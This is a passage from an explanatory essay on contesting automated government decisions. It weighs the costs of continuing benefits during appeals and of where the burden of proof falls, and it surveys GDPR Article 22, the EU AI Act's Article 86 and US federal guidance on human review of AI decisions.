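The reversal rates in *Mathews* give a rough idea of when an agency should keep paying people who appeal. Using them this way means treating people who won as eligible and people who lost as ineligible, although some reversals rested on new evidence. Among people who appealed after losing the first reconsideration, 58.6% won, so there were about 0.7 ineligible people for every eligible one. Continuing their payments would have been worthwhile even if a missed payment harmed an eligible person no more than an overpayment harmed the public.

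But a right to be paid while waiting would also attract people with weak cases, as the Court predicted. At the extreme, everyone denied benefits would appeal. If only 12.2% of them were eligible, there would be 7.2 ineligible people for every eligible one, so to justify paying them all, a missed payment would have to do 7.2 times as much harm as an overpayment. If the agency could later recover half of the overpayments, that ratio would fall to 3.6. For a family with $940 in savings and no wages, a year without payments could easily do that much harm.

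Faster decisions avoid much of this conflict, because a short wait reduces the harm to eligible people and the overpayments to ineligible ones. About three-quarters of the reversals in *Mathews* came at the first reconsideration, which typically took two months. An agency could keep paying everyone for those two months and then stop paying people who lost the reconsideration, unless they showed serious hardship.

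Voter registration is simpler because keeping someone on the roll during a challenge does almost no harm unless they vote, and election officials can set a disputed ballot aside until they settle the question. Aviation is harder because the agency can't reverse an attack, but it can search the traveller thoroughly instead of barring them while it reconsiders its decision.

### Who has to prove the case

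A hearing helps people less when they have to prove something they cannot document. In *Mathews*, the worker had to keep showing that they were disabled. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove income that the government had assumed. Travellers on the No Fly List may have to answer evidence they cannot see.

The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose 100 eligible and 300 ineligible people contest their removal, and the records settle every case correctly except those of 30 eligible and 180 ineligible people, which remain unresolved. If the burden is on the person, the 30 eligible people stay wrongly removed, whereas if it is on the agency, the 180 ineligible people are wrongly reinstated.

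In the earlier model, an uncorrected false removal costs 90 more than a corrected one, so the 30 uncorrected removals add 2,700. The 180 false retentions cost 1,800, which is less, so the agency should carry the burden. If each false retention cost 20 instead of 10, the 180 would cost 3,600, and the person facing removal should carry the burden instead. An agency can also shrink the undecided group by using records it already holds, as Texas did with its driving-licence files.

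### Legal rights to contest an automated decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own account and contest the result. A law can also authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, which is the more likely route for public benefits.

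Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, doesn't apply if an official genuinely decides each case, but a token signature may not be enough to avoid it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency that removes nearly everyone above a certain score could face the same argument.

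The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision based on such a system ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help them prepare an appeal, but the article doesn't create a right to appeal. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems until December 2027 at the latest.

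In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that use AI in high-impact decisions to offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and gave the agencies a year to comply. This guidance, which replaced a 2024 version, does not apply to national security systems, the county offices that maintain voter rolls, or the state agencies that run food stamps. People in those cases depend on older rights, such as the hearing that *Goldberg* requires before welfare stops.

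Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 requires an agency to keep paying someone while they contest a decision. A claimant with a right to human review can therefore still miss a rent payment before the review begins.
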